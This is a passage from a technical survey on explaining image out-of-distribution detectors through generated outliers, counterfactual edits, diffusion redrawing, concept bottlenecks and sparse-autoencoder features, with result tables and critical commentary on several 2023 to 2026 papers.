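In an extension called Dream-ID, Du and colleagues also sample the dense part of the same learned embedding, by starting from points with close neighbours and adding little noise. The resulting pictures show what lies in that region, though they could be mistaken for a visualisation of the accepted set. Using them as extra training images raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 87.28% to 88.46%.

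*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the same kind of embedding but looks for boundaries between classes. It moves each training image's features in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the features that need the fewest steps, moves them two steps past the boundary, and decodes them with Stable Diffusion. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, training on these images gave an average FPR95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for Dream-OOD. GOOD's best figure on the same benchmark is 19.50%, and its comparison table does not include BOOD. On the 100 ImageNet classes, BOOD reached 35.37%, worse than GOOD's 30.82% with the energy score.

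The boundary between two known classes differs from the boundary of the accepted set. At a class boundary the two largest logits are equal, but they can be high or low. The earlier image with logits (6, 6, 0) for cat, dog and truck lies exactly on such a boundary, yet by the energy score it is more in-distribution than the clear picture of a cat. A step past the boundary may also land in the neighbouring class. Liao and colleagues found that with more steps the pictures gradually become images of another class or leave the training distribution, and they warn that too many steps can bring a feature back into the in-distribution region. Some of BOOD's outliers may therefore be images that a good detector should accept.

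## What must change in an image before a detector accepts it?

Generated images show what a detector accepts, but not why it rejected a particular photograph. A counterfactual helps explain that rejection. It is a version of the photograph, changed as little as possible, that the detector accepts. Comparing the two versions shows a change that was enough to reverse the decision.

For a rejected image $x$, the counterfactual is

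$$x^{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x'}\, d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad S(x') \ge \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the detector's threshold and $d$ measures the size of the change. If the score varies continuously, the smallest change ends exactly at the threshold, because going any further would be unnecessary. If the detector already accepts $x$, the smallest change is none at all. In practice one can replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise $d(x,x') + c\,\max(0,\lambda - S(x'))$ for some large constant $c$.

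### What counts as a small change

The earlier image of a cat and a dog, with logits (6, 6, 0) for cat, dog and truck, shows how the answer depends on both the score and the distance. Suppose the softmax detector has a threshold of 0.95 and the energy detector a threshold of 5. The table measures changes in the logits, as if we could edit them directly.

| Change | New logits | Softmax maximum | Energy score | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
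|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 6, 0) | 0.50 | 6.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaken the dog | (6, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 6.05 | 3 | 3 |
| Strengthen the cat | (9, 6, 0) | 0.95 | 9.05 | 3 | 3 |
| Half of each | (7.5, 4.5, 0) | 0.95 | 7.55 | 3 | 2.1 |

The energy detector accepts the original image, so its counterfactual is the image itself. Weakening the dog even lowers the energy score. The softmax detector rejects the original, and any of the three edits gets it accepted. The edits are practically tied when measured by the sum of their changes, but the one that makes both changes by half is the smallest by Euclidean distance. Swapping the two animals gives three more edits of the same sizes. The softmax detector therefore has no single natural counterfactual here, and a picture with the dog removed would show only one of several sufficient changes.

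Pixel distances between images raise a further problem, because they don't correspond to changes in content. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits, where the in-distribution images are red digits and ones of any colour. A green seven is out-of-distribution. Erasing its horizontal bar, which leaves a one, or recolouring it red would make it in-distribution.

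Suppose the seven covers 100 pixels on a black background, 30 of them in the bar. Erasing the bar changes 30 colour values from full to zero. Recolouring the seven changes 200 values, because each of its pixels loses its green and gains red. A search for the smallest pixel change would therefore erase the bar and leave the colour unchanged. If the distance compared only outlines, recolouring would count as no change.

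An unrestricted search would probably find neither edit. Like plain ascent, it would tend to produce high-frequency noise. Invisible noise is a very small change by any pixel distance, so it would satisfy the definition, but it would explain almost nothing about the content of the image. Methods for image counterfactuals therefore need an image prior as well as a distance.

### Training a generator to make the edits

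Liznerski and colleagues supply the prior by training a separate network to edit images. They work in anomaly detection, where in-distribution images are called "normal" and scores rise with abnormality. If $a(x)$ is such a score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then $S(x) = 1 - a(x)$. They define a counterfactual as an image with $a(x') \approx 0$ within a fixed distance of the original. This is stricter than crossing the threshold, so their edits can continue after the detector accepts the image.

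The editing network $G(x,\tau,k)$ takes an image, a target score $\tau$ and a number $k$ that selects one of several kinds of edit, which they call concepts. They used two concepts and three targets: 0, 0.5 and 1. Write $\bar x = G(x,\tau,k)$ for the edited image. The design adapts DISSECT, an earlier method for explaining classifiers, and its training combines five terms:

- The score term is the cross-entropy $-\tau\log a(\bar x) - (1-\tau)\log(1-a(\bar x))$, which moves the detector's score for the edited image towards the target. (The formula in *Reimagining Anomalies* lacks the minus signs.)
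- The adversarial term keeps the edits realistic. A second network learns to tell edited images from real ones, and the generator learns to mislead it.
- The reconstruction term, $\lVert x - G(x,a(x),k)\rVert_1$, requires the generator to return the image unchanged when the target equals the score the image already has.
- The cycle term, $\lVert x - G(\bar x,a(x),k)\rVert_1$, requires the generator to turn the edited image back into the original.
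- The concept term trains a small classifier to work out $k$ by comparing the image before and after the edit, and trains the generator to make this easy.

The concept term produces several distinct counterfactuals for one image. If both values of $k$ led to the same edit, the classifier could identify $k$ only by chance. For the green seven, the generator can satisfy this term by erasing the bar for one value and recolouring the digit for the other.

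None of the five terms measures the distance between $x$ and $\bar x$. The reconstruction and cycle terms encourage small edits indirectly, and on most datasets they have a hundred times the weight of the score term. But a large change adds no cycle loss if the generator can undo it. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge that the generator sometimes changes more than necessary, such as both the colour and the digit when changing either would be enough.

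### Edited digits, ships and road signs

Liznerski and colleagues tested three detectors. One is a binary classifier that separates normal images from an auxiliary collection, such as handwritten letters when the normal images are digits. Hypersphere classification uses the same two sets but scores an image by its distance from a centre in feature space. Deep SVDD also scores images by distance from a centre, but learns from unlabelled data without the auxiliary collection. The detectors are small networks trained for the study, and Deep SVDD needed a slightly altered training objective to keep its scores between 0 and 1. Each detector needs its own generator, so explaining a new detector requires training a new generator.

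The tests covered 77 choices of normal classes from four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), coloured versions of them, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When cyan digits and ones were normal, the edits for the binary classifier turned other digits into ones of the same colour, or made them cyan without changing their shape. When eights and nines were normal, some digits became eights and others became nines. When speed limit signs were normal, the generator changed an "end of 80 km/h limit" sign into an 80 km/h limit sign.

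On CIFAR-10, with ships as the normal class, the edits replaced other objects with ships that kept the original object's colour. The two concepts differed mainly in their backgrounds. The generator changed the object and its surroundings together, so these pictures don't show whether the detector accepts them because of the ship, the water or both. Editing only the background would separate these possibilities.

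The binary classifier's edits also depend on its auxiliary collection, which was CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. Training on the same ships with a different collection could have produced a different detector and different edits.

### Do the edits resemble normal images?

Liznerski and colleagues checked whether each detector could still tell the edited images from real normal ones. An AUROC of 50% means it could not. The table adds the same detector's AUROC on the unedited anomalies, which they report separately. Relative FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance between edited and normal images, divided by the distance between unedited anomalies and normal images. Values above 100% mean that editing moved the images further from the normal ones. For the last column, they trained a new detector with edited images in place of the normal training set and tested it on real images. All figures are percentages,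 averaged over different choices of what counts as normal, which is a single class or, for coloured digits, one colour plus the digit one.

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC before editing | AUROC after editing | Relative FID | AUROC after retraining on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Binary classifier | 97.7 | 72.0 | 43 | 91.3 |
| MNIST | Hypersphere | 97.6 | 80.8 | 68 | 85.6 |
| MNIST | Deep SVDD | 78.8 | 75.2 | 100 | 46.2 |
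| Coloured digits | Binary classifier | 97.1 | 55.6 | 56 | 80.6 |
| Coloured digits | Hypersphere | 95.7 | 55.8 | 95 | 81.7 |
| Coloured digits | Deep SVDD | 76.9 | 61.5 | 83 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Binary classifier | 96.0 | 47.5 | 116 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hypersphere | 95.9 | 49.9 | 300 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep SVDD | 55.4 | 54.6 | 116 | 50.8 |

Editing anomalies clearly changes their scores under the binary and hypersphere detectors. On coloured digits and CIFAR-10, these detectors separate the original anomalies from normal images almost perfectly, but the edited versions are nearly indistinguishable from normal images. Editing works less well on plain digits. Liznerski and colleagues suspect this is because there are few ways to turn a given digit into, say, a seven, so requiring two distinct edits makes some of the edited images less normal.

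An AUROC near 50% means little for Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, because this detector could hardly recognise the anomalies even before they were edited. The generator did not need to change them, and its outputs were sometimes just copies. Yet the concept classifier identified the value of $k$ in 97.1% of these cases. Because the detector is so weak, the differences between the two concepts must come mostly from the generator's own training. High concept accuracy therefore shows that the edits differ from each other, but not that the detector responds to the difference.

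The CIFAR-10 results for the two stronger detectors are more troubling. The hypersphere detector cannot distinguish its edited images from normal ones, although by relative FID they are three times as far from the normal images as the anomalies it rejected. When Liznerski and colleagues trained new detectors on edited images, the AUROC fell from about 96% to between 55% and 59%. So the edited images pass the detector but apparently lack most of what a new detector would need to learn the class. The effect can be stronger for individual classes such as cats, where the binary classifier's AUROC after editing was only 30%, meaning that edited images usually scored as more normal than real cats.

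These edited images resemble the fooling images found by ascent on a classifier's confidence, despite the adversarial term that is supposed to keep them realistic. The detector does accept them, but some of the generator's visible changes may not be needed for acceptance. The ships in the paper's main CIFAR-10 figure are a favourable case, because ships had the best retraining result of the ten classes for the binary classifier, at 72%, compared with 53% for birds, cats and deer. Retraining worked much better on traffic signs, with 90.1% for the binary classifier, so the weakness is not common to all photographs.

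### A detector that learned to reject blue

Liznerski and colleagues also used the edits to expose an unintended cue. They treated red digits and ones as normal and trained a binary classifier to separate them from blue anomalies only. Such a classifier can learn that blue means abnormal, which would not help it detect a yellow eight. Its AUROC over anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for the classifier trained with coloured letters.

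The edits also differed between the two classifiers. With the classifier trained on letters, the generator made anomalies red or changed them into the digit one. With the other classifier, it produced a roughly normal version of a blue zero, but no sensible version of a cyan five or a yellow eight. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased towards treating blue as abnormal.

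The conclusion is very likely correct, given how the classifier was trained and how far its AUROC fell. The pictures alone are weaker evidence. If the classifier already accepts a yellow eight, the generator has no need to edit it, which would explain the lack of a useful edit. But the generator would also fail to produce one if it had never been trained on yellow eights. If it was trained on the same data as the detector, as the method allows, that data contained no yellow anomalies. Changing a digit's colour directly and recording the score would distinguish between these explanations, much as tests with colour-swapped medical images do.

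### Moving an input in two steps

A single edit can change both an image's general appearance and what it depicts. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) separates these changes by dividing an input's features into discriminative ones, which help to tell the in-distribution classes apart, and non-discriminative ones, which don't. A far-out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in both kinds of feature, while a near-out-of-distribution input differs only in its discriminative features.

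Suppose a classifier has to distinguish shapes, and its training data consist of red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is far out-of-distribution. Changing its colour to blue makes it near out-of-distribution, and then changing its shape to a circle makes it in-distribution. The blue hexagon shows that colour was only part of what made the original image out-of-distribution.

The method works as follows:

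1. Describe the training data by their principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which they vary most.
2. Find a small set of components $z_d$ from which a simple classifier can predict the class with little uncertainty, such that the remaining components $z_n$ leave it uncertain.
3. Fit Gaussian mixture densities $p_n$ and $p_d$ to the two groups of components in the training data.
4. Change the input to reduce $-\log p_n(z_n)$, and then change it again to reduce $-\log p_d(z_d)$.

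Keshtmand and colleagues demonstrate this in two dimensions with two classes centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, which differ only in horizontal position. An out-of-distribution point at $(0,2)$ first moves down towards the horizontal axis, ending between the classes, and then sideways to one of the centres. The user can also reverse the order, so the intermediate point depends on that choice as well as on the data.

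They then tested the method on five small tables of data, mostly medical, and compared it with three existing methods that change a classifier's prediction. The two-step edits were smaller than those of all three other methods on four of the five tables. In the diabetes data, correcting only the non-discriminative features required an average change of 1.27, while correcting only the discriminative ones required 3.43, so most of the necessary change was in features related to the class.

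To judge realism, they measured how well a detector could separate the counterfactuals from real in-distribution data, with a lower AUROC counted as better. The two-step method scored 0.860 on the wine data, against 0.994 for its best rival, and 0.052 on the diabetes data, against 0.364. But an AUROC of 0.052 means that a counterfactual scores as more in-distribution than a real example about 95% of the time, so it is not a sign of realism. Maximising the density pushes counterfactuals to a higher density than most real data, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Stopping at the threshold would avoid this.

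The method explains its own detector, which consists of the Gaussian densities it fits. Explaining another detector would require using that detector's score in both steps, but such a score usually doesn't separate into discriminative and non-discriminative parts. Keshtmand and colleagues also didn't test the method on images. They consider their search suitable only for data with few dimensions because it compares many combinations of components, and they doubt that principal components would describe more complex data well.

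### Using the size of the change as the score

A detector can also use counterfactuals to reach its decision. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, start from the observation that in-distribution images tend to lie further from the boundaries between a classifier's classes than out-of-distribution images do. For each class other than the predicted one, their detector finds a nearby point that the classifier would assign to that class. The score is the average distance to these points, divided by the distance from the image to the mean of the training data:

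$$S_{\text{CF}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y\ne \hat y}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{CF}(\phi(x),y)-\phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(x)-\mu\rVert_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ is its mean over the training images, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\mathrm{CF}(\phi(x),y)$ is the counterfactual for class $y$. Stoica and colleagues find the counterfactual with either NNCE or NICE. NNCE uses the nearest training example with the desired prediction. NICE also starts from such an example but copies only some of its feature values into the original, so the counterfactual is closer to the original.

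These counterfactuals change the predicted class, but not necessarily whether the detector accepts the image. The smallest change that moves a rejected image into another class would often leave it rejected, because the image would still be close to the class boundary, and this detector is based on the assumption that out-of-distribution images lie near such boundaries. The cat-and-dog image lies exactly on a boundary, so its distance to the dog class is zero.

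The table compares the new score with two distance-based detectors. FPR95 and AUROC are percentages averaged over four foreign datasets. fDBD is an earlier, faster method that approximates the distances to class boundaries. The new score uses NICE for CIFAR-10 and NNCE for the other two datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.07 / 89.24 | 53.33 / 82.90 | 38.95 / 89.08 |
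| fDBD | 23.81 / 93.16 | 51.42 / 81.95 | 35.01 / 90.21 |
| Counterfactual distance | 25.80 / 93.50 | 13.79 / 97.05 | 33.55 / 92.55 |

The method is competitive on CIFAR-10, slightly ahead on ImageNet-200 and far ahead on CIFAR-100. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring distances to more class boundaries may explain the CIFAR-100 result. Their further test gives this only limited support, because using the 25 most probable alternative classes instead of all of them raised FPR95 by just over one point, to 14.93%. Such a large improvement on one dataset needs independent replication before anyone bases an explanation on it.

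Stoica and colleagues use training images as the explanation. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. They then display the 3s whose features are closest to those of the 8, followed by the closest examples from the other classes. The 8 is nearer to the 2s than to the 3s and doesn't look much like any of the retrieved images, which suggests that the network never learned this digit. In another case, the network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0. Its closest neighbours from other classes were similar-looking 5s, which suggests that the image shows a known digit with an unusual appearance.

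Every picture is a real training image, so no generator can add misleading details. However, the retrieved 2 differs from the 8 in many ways at once, and the display doesn't show which difference affected the score. Stoica and colleagues note that they demonstrate the explanations only through case studies and have not tested them with users. On this digit task, the detector accepted 44.26% of the unfamiliar digits at the 95% setting, so it would accept many 8s, leaving no rejection to explain.

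### Detectors that redraw the image

Other detectors alter every input image and score it by how much it changed. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023) introduces one called Lift, Map, Detect. It hides parts of the image and uses a diffusion model trained on in-distribution images to fill them in. If the result differs greatly from the original, the detector treats the image as out-of-distribution. The filled-in regions show what is likely under the diffusion model given the visible regions, without influence from a classifier or separate detector.

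MoodCat uses a generative adversarial network to draw a new image from both the input image and the classifier's predicted label. If the label is right, the network can reproduce the input. If a classifier of animals labels a house number "bird", the label conflicts with the image, and the new image should differ visibly from the input. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *DIFFGUARD* that such networks are too difficult to train on ImageNet, and use existing diffusion models instead.

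DiffGuard processes an image in four steps:

1. The classifier predicts a label.
2. The diffusion model runs in reverse and converts the image into noise by a deterministic rule, so that denoising without any label would approximately restore it.
3. The model removes the noise again while guidance pulls the image towards the predicted label.
4. The detector compares the new image with the original and accepts the input if they are similar enough.

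One version guides the image with the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the label, computed on the estimated clean image, as in the guided sampling described earlier. It also erases random patches before computing the gradient, which makes the gradient sharper and stronger. Gao and colleagues found that without these two measures, the model made no visible change to the image, and the average AUROC on ImageNet was 55.59%. With both, the average AUROC was 76.64%, and the model visibly changed an image towards a wrong label but left it almost intact when the label was correct.

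Another version uses a diffusion model that accepts labels directly. It applies the label only in regions that strongly influenced the classifier's prediction, and restores the rest of the image without it. This limits damage to images with correct labels, but it also prevents the label from altering the background, even if the background is what makes the image unusual.

Part of the difference between the original and the new image is unrelated to the label. The version with classifier guidance stops adding noise once the image has deteriorated by a set amount. Gao and colleagues found that in-distribution images deteriorate faster, so they go through fewer steps and are reconstructed more faithfully. This helps detection, but an out-of-distribution image may change more because it went through more steps.

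On CIFAR-10, with foreign images from two similar datasets, DiffGuard's average AUROC was 90.88%, about the same as the nearest-neighbour detector's 90.55%. Gao and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a hypothetical perfect one, which gave every in-distribution image its true label and every foreign image a random label. The AUROC rose to 98.43% and FPR95 fell from 49.08% to 7.53%. They take this as evidence that DiffGuard works better when the classifier is more accurate.

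Accuracy can explain only part of the 7.5-point gain in AUROC. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabel about 4 or 5% of test images, and correcting the labels of 5% of the in-distribution images could raise the AUROC by at most 5 percentage points. The rest must come from the random labels. A real classifier tends to give a foreign image the label of the class it most resembles, such as "truck" for a bus, and redrawing a bus as a truck may change little. A random label is more likely to force a drastic change, which makes the foreign image easier to detect.

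On ImageNet, DiffGuard worked best when combined with other detectors. Adding it to the nearest-neighbour detector raised the average AUROC from 80.83% to 82.87%. The version with classifier guidance takes about 20 seconds per image on one graphics processor. This is slow for a deployed detector, but the delay would matter less when explaining a few selected rejections.

DiffGuard's images show which changes contributed to its own score, since that score is the difference between input and output. They don't generally explain another detector, because a label guides the edit, not that detector's score. The baseline softmax detector is a partial exception. Its score is the predicted label's probability, so while that label remains the most probable, classifier guidance edits the image in a direction that makes the detector more likely to accept it. The result is still not a proper counterfactual,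 because the edit doesn't stop at the detector's threshold.

For a Mahalanobis or energy detector, one could start from the same reversed image, replace the label's log-probability with the detector's score, and try successively larger guidance strengths until the score reached the threshold. The edit would then depend on the detector being explained, although the diffusion model would still determine the details it drew.

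## Which concepts and image regions explain a detector's score?

A generated picture or a counterfactual shows many properties at once, so the viewer has to decide which of them the detector responded to. Concept-based explanations are meant to name that property, and region maps to mark where it appears in the image.

### Rebuilding a detector from concepts

A concept, in this literature, is a direction in a network's feature space that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as stripes or fur. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, use concepts to explain off-the-shelf detectors. They cut the classifier at a late layer, where each position on a coarse grid over the image has its own feature vector, and force the image through a bottleneck:

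1. Compute the feature vector $u_p(x)$ at every grid position $p$.
2. Replace it with its concept scores, the inner products $\langle u_p(x), c_i\rangle$ with unit vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$. There are far fewer concepts than features.
3. Rebuild the features from the concept scores with a small network $g$.
4. Feed the rebuilt features to the rest of the classifier, which stays unchanged, and compute the detector's score from the result.

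If the concepts capture everything the detector uses, it should work as well on the rebuilt features as on the original ones. Detection completeness measures how nearly this holds for a set of concepts $C$:

$$\eta(C) = \frac{\sup_g \text{AUROC}_{g,C} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC} - 0.5}.$$

Completeness compares the best AUROC that any $g$ can reach from the concept scores with the original detector's AUROC. It subtracts 0.5, the AUROC of a random score, from each and divides the first result by the second. If the original AUROC is 0.90 and the best AUROC from the concept scores is 0.86, completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

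A complete set can still be useless to a viewer if accepted and rejected images have similar scores on every concept. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure concept separability. For each image they take the strongest response to each concept anywhere on the grid, which gives a vector $v(x)$ of $m$ numbers. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the means of these vectors over the images that the detector accepts and rejects. Separability is

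$$J_{\text{sep}}(C) = (\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}),$$

where the matrix $S_w$ measures how much the vectors scatter around their own group's mean. The two groups follow the detector's verdicts and not the images' true origin, so a foreign image that the detector wrongly accepts counts as accepted. This is the right choice for explaining a detector, mistakes included.

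Nobody has to label patches as "fur" or "sea". The method learns the concept vectors and $g$ together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log \hat p_y(x)\big] + w_1 R - w_2 J_{\text{score}} - w_3 J_{\text{feat}} + w_4 J_{\text{sep}}.$$

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, where $\hat p_y$ is the probability of the correct class computed from rebuilt features. $R$ favours concepts whose best-matching patches resemble one another and discourages duplicates. $J_{\text{score}}$ is the squared difference between the detector's original and rebuilt scores on each image, and $J_{\text{feat}}$ is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt features. The method needs class labels for the first term, and it needs a set of foreign images because the score and separability terms compare them with in-distribution images.

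### Five detectors and fifty animals

Choi and colleagues tested the method on an Inception-V3 network that classifies photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 92.13% accuracy. They learned 100 concepts for each detector, using everyday photographs without any of the 50 animals as the foreign training images. The table gives detection completeness on two other sets of foreign images. "Classifier concepts" come from the same procedure with $w_2$, $w_3$ and $w_4$ set to zero, which reduces it to an earlier method for explaining classifiers. Generalized ODIN is a version of ODIN that needs no foreign images for tuning.

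| Detector | Scenes, classifier concepts | Scenes, all terms | Textures, classifier concepts | Textures, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.774 | 0.960 | 0.593 | 0.937 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 | 0.618 | 0.945 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 | 0.557 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 | 0.591 | 0.949 |

The classifier concepts preserve almost all of the network's accuracy, scoring at least 0.977 on the corresponding measure for classification. But they lose between a quarter and a third of most detectors' above-chance performance on scenes, and about 40% on textures. Concepts that are enough to explain the predicted class can therefore leave out much of what the detector uses.

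Some of this gap may come from $g$ rather than the concepts. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so training for accuracy alone does little to make $g$ restore the overall level of the logits. The energy score depends on that level and has the lowest completeness of the five with classifier concepts. In this setting, Choi and colleagues found that the rebuilt detector scores had a very different distribution from the original scores, and that adding the other terms made the two distributions much more similar.

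For the energy detector on scenes, adding the separability term lowered completeness from 0.965 to 0.943. Weighting the term heavily also made the concepts less coherent, so that few patches matched a concept closely enough to illustrate it. The concepts that best separate accepted from rejected images are therefore not always ones a person can recognise.

### Dividing the credit

With 100 concepts, a viewer needs to know which ones matter. Choi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The credit for concept $c_i$ is the average increase in completeness when it joins a subset $C'$ of the others:

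$$\text{credit}(c_i) = \sum_{C'\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}} \frac{\eta(C'\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(C')}{m\binom{m-1}{|C'|}}.$$

Completeness is computed separately for each class the classifier predicts, so a concept can matter for images classified as dolphins but not for those classified as sheep.

Suppose there are only two concepts, skin and sea. Completeness is 0 with neither, 0.6 with skin alone, 0.5 with sea alone and 0.8 with both. Skin adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.45. Sea likewise gets 0.35, and the two credits add up to 0.8. Much of what the two concepts contribute overlaps, and the Shapley value splits that overlap equally between them.

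For images that the classifier labels "dolphin", the two most important concepts for the energy detector were what Choi and colleagues call "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". They regard both as consistent with human intuition, but the second describes the background. An energy detector that relies on it might reject a dolphin in a tiled pool or give too high a score to a boat at sea. A picture of a dolphin at sea would not reveal this dependence, because the animal and the water appear together.

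The concepts can also explain individual mistakes. For the class "collie", the leading concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The energy detector accepted one out-of-distribution photograph from the scenes set that contained fur and scored as high for furry skin as a typical collie. The classifier also labelled a horse as a collie, and the detector rejected the image because its concept scores were unlike those of collies. Choi and colleagues report that classifier errors are the most common cause of detection failures.

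The phrases in quotation marks are people's descriptions of the patches that best match each vector. Another person might describe the "dolphin-like skin" patches as smooth grey shading, which would also fit a wet rock. Choi and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. They argue that this would be harder than testing explanations of a classifier, because users would have to judge whether an image fits a whole distribution after seeing only a few examples.

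### What an incomplete set hides

The Shapley value divides credit only among the concepts in the set. Suppose a detector responds partly to image sharpness, no concept represents sharpness, and the sharpest training images are close-ups of fur. The fur concept would then receive credit that belongs to sharpness, and the explanation would look reasonable. From a completeness of 0.67, the viewer could at least tell that something is missing, but not what it is.

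Completeness compares two AUROCs, and detectors with equal AUROCs can accept different images, so high completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the detector's decisions. The score term in the training objective reduces this problem by matching scores image by image, but only on the training data. Completeness also depends on the foreign set. In the table, the same concepts are slightly less complete on textures than on scenes. A feature that doesn't vary between the test sets can be missing from the concepts without lowering completeness.

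The bottleneck also sits at a single layer, so it can explain only the part of the score that depends on that layer and later ones. Concepts learned at a late layer would not explain how the full Mahalanobis detector, which also uses early layers, responds to edges and simple textures.

### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Several detectors from 2026 take their concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder expands a network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any input. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, without using any detector's score.

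SAID, which Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compares an image's active features with those typical of its predicted class $\hat c$. It trains one autoencoder for each of several layers of a frozen classifier. If $z_l(x)$ is the image's sparse code at layer $l$ and $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ is the average code of training images of that class, the score is the mean cosine similarity over the layers $L$:

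$$S_{\text{SAID}}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \frac{z_l(x)\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}.$$

If three features represent fur, a dog's face and lettering, a dog class might have an average code of (3, 2, 0). An image with the code (1, 0, 3) has a cosine similarity of only 0.26 to that average. Without the lettering, its code would be (1, 0, 0) and its similarity 0.83, despite the weak fur feature and missing face. Surplus features can therefore lower the similarity more than missing ones, while the overall strength of the code has no effect.

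SAID averaged 92.4% AUROC over eight out-of-distribution datasets, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution set and a vision transformer as the classifier. The best of seven existing detectors averaged 89.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from four sets of images that look unlike ImageNet photographs: textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images. On the other four sets, SAID averaged 87.3% and a relative version of the Mahalanobis score averaged 87.0%. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, SAID led by only 0.3 points across all eight sets.

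The use of early layers probably explains this pattern. Karmacharya and colleagues found that textures and artificially corrupted photographs were easiest to separate at earlier layers, while one of the sets with similar-looking objects was easiest at the last layer. Layer-by-layer scores can therefore roughly indicate whether an image is unusual in appearance or in content.

Karmacharya and colleagues used a vision-language model to give each feature a short label, such as "white and brown dogs", based on the training images that activate it most strongly. They then used the model to check whether the labels of an image's three most active features at each layer fitted the image. The labels fitted in-distribution images more often than out-of-distribution ones, especially at later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues advise reading this result "diagnostically rather than causally", because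 a mismatch at a late layer may originate in an earlier one.

The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because all the labels describe ImageNet training images and are less likely to fit images of anything else. In addition, up to 384 of the 2,048 features can be active at once in the transformer's later layers, so the three strongest may account for only a small part of the similarity.

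### Testing a prediction by adding its concept

CAPS, which Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, changes the activations and measures the response. For each class, it finds the 20 sparse features with the highest average activation on the training images, adds up their directions and scales the sum to a unit vector $v_c$. At test time it adds a small multiple of the predicted class's vector to the activation $h$ in the last layer of a vision transformer, and records the change in that class's logit:

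$$\Delta \ell_{\hat c} = \ell_{\hat c}(h+\beta v_{\hat c}) - \ell_{\hat c}(h).$$

A large change marks the image as out-of-distribution. The reason lies in the normalisation step that the transformer applies before computing its logits, which fixes the length of the activation and leaves its direction. If the activation already points along the concept vector, adding more of that vector barely turns it. In a simplified case where the class weights also point along $v_{\hat c}$ and the average activation is zero, the change is proportional to

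$$\frac{\beta \sin^2\theta}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the concept vector. An image at 30 degrees responds a quarter as much as one at 90 degrees. The formula also contains the length of the activation, so two images with equally strong evidence for the class, relative to their other features, can still get different scores.

Chhetri and colleagues held out some classes from each of three kinds of medical image as out-of-distribution data. In the endoscopy set, for example, three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract were in-distribution and the other five classes were out-of-distribution. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 as percentages.

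| Detector | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 79.58 / 55.38 | 93.67 / 24.80 | 95.28 / 23.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.10 / 40.68 | 90.24 / 28.45 | 93.53 / 26.44 |
| Energy | 63.64 / 67.90 | 83.84 / 38.08 | 93.41 / 23.74 |
| Maximum softmax | 50.99 / 97.20 | 51.81 / 96.38 | 92.23 / 32.36 |

Of the 13 detectors compared, CAPS had the best results on retinal scans and tissue slides, but the Mahalanobis score did clearly better on endoscopy. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that 800 images per class were too few to learn good concepts. The endoscopy results also varied more with the number of concepts and the size of the perturbation, which fits this explanation.

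They also asked a clinical expert, who did not know how they had chosen the images, to examine the endoscopy concepts. Each group contained images that strongly activated a feature, plus one foreign image that barely activated it but that the classifier had confidently put in the same class. The expert identified visual characteristics shared within the groups, such as the opening of the pylorus, and picked out the foreign images because they lacked them. This is better evidence for the names than a language model's labels, though it comes from one person.

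A recognisable concept may still be incidental to the class. The expert identified one feature as faecal staining, which depends partly on how well the patient's bowel was cleaned before the examination. The expert's task also tested only whether the features are coherent, not how much each contributes to the score.

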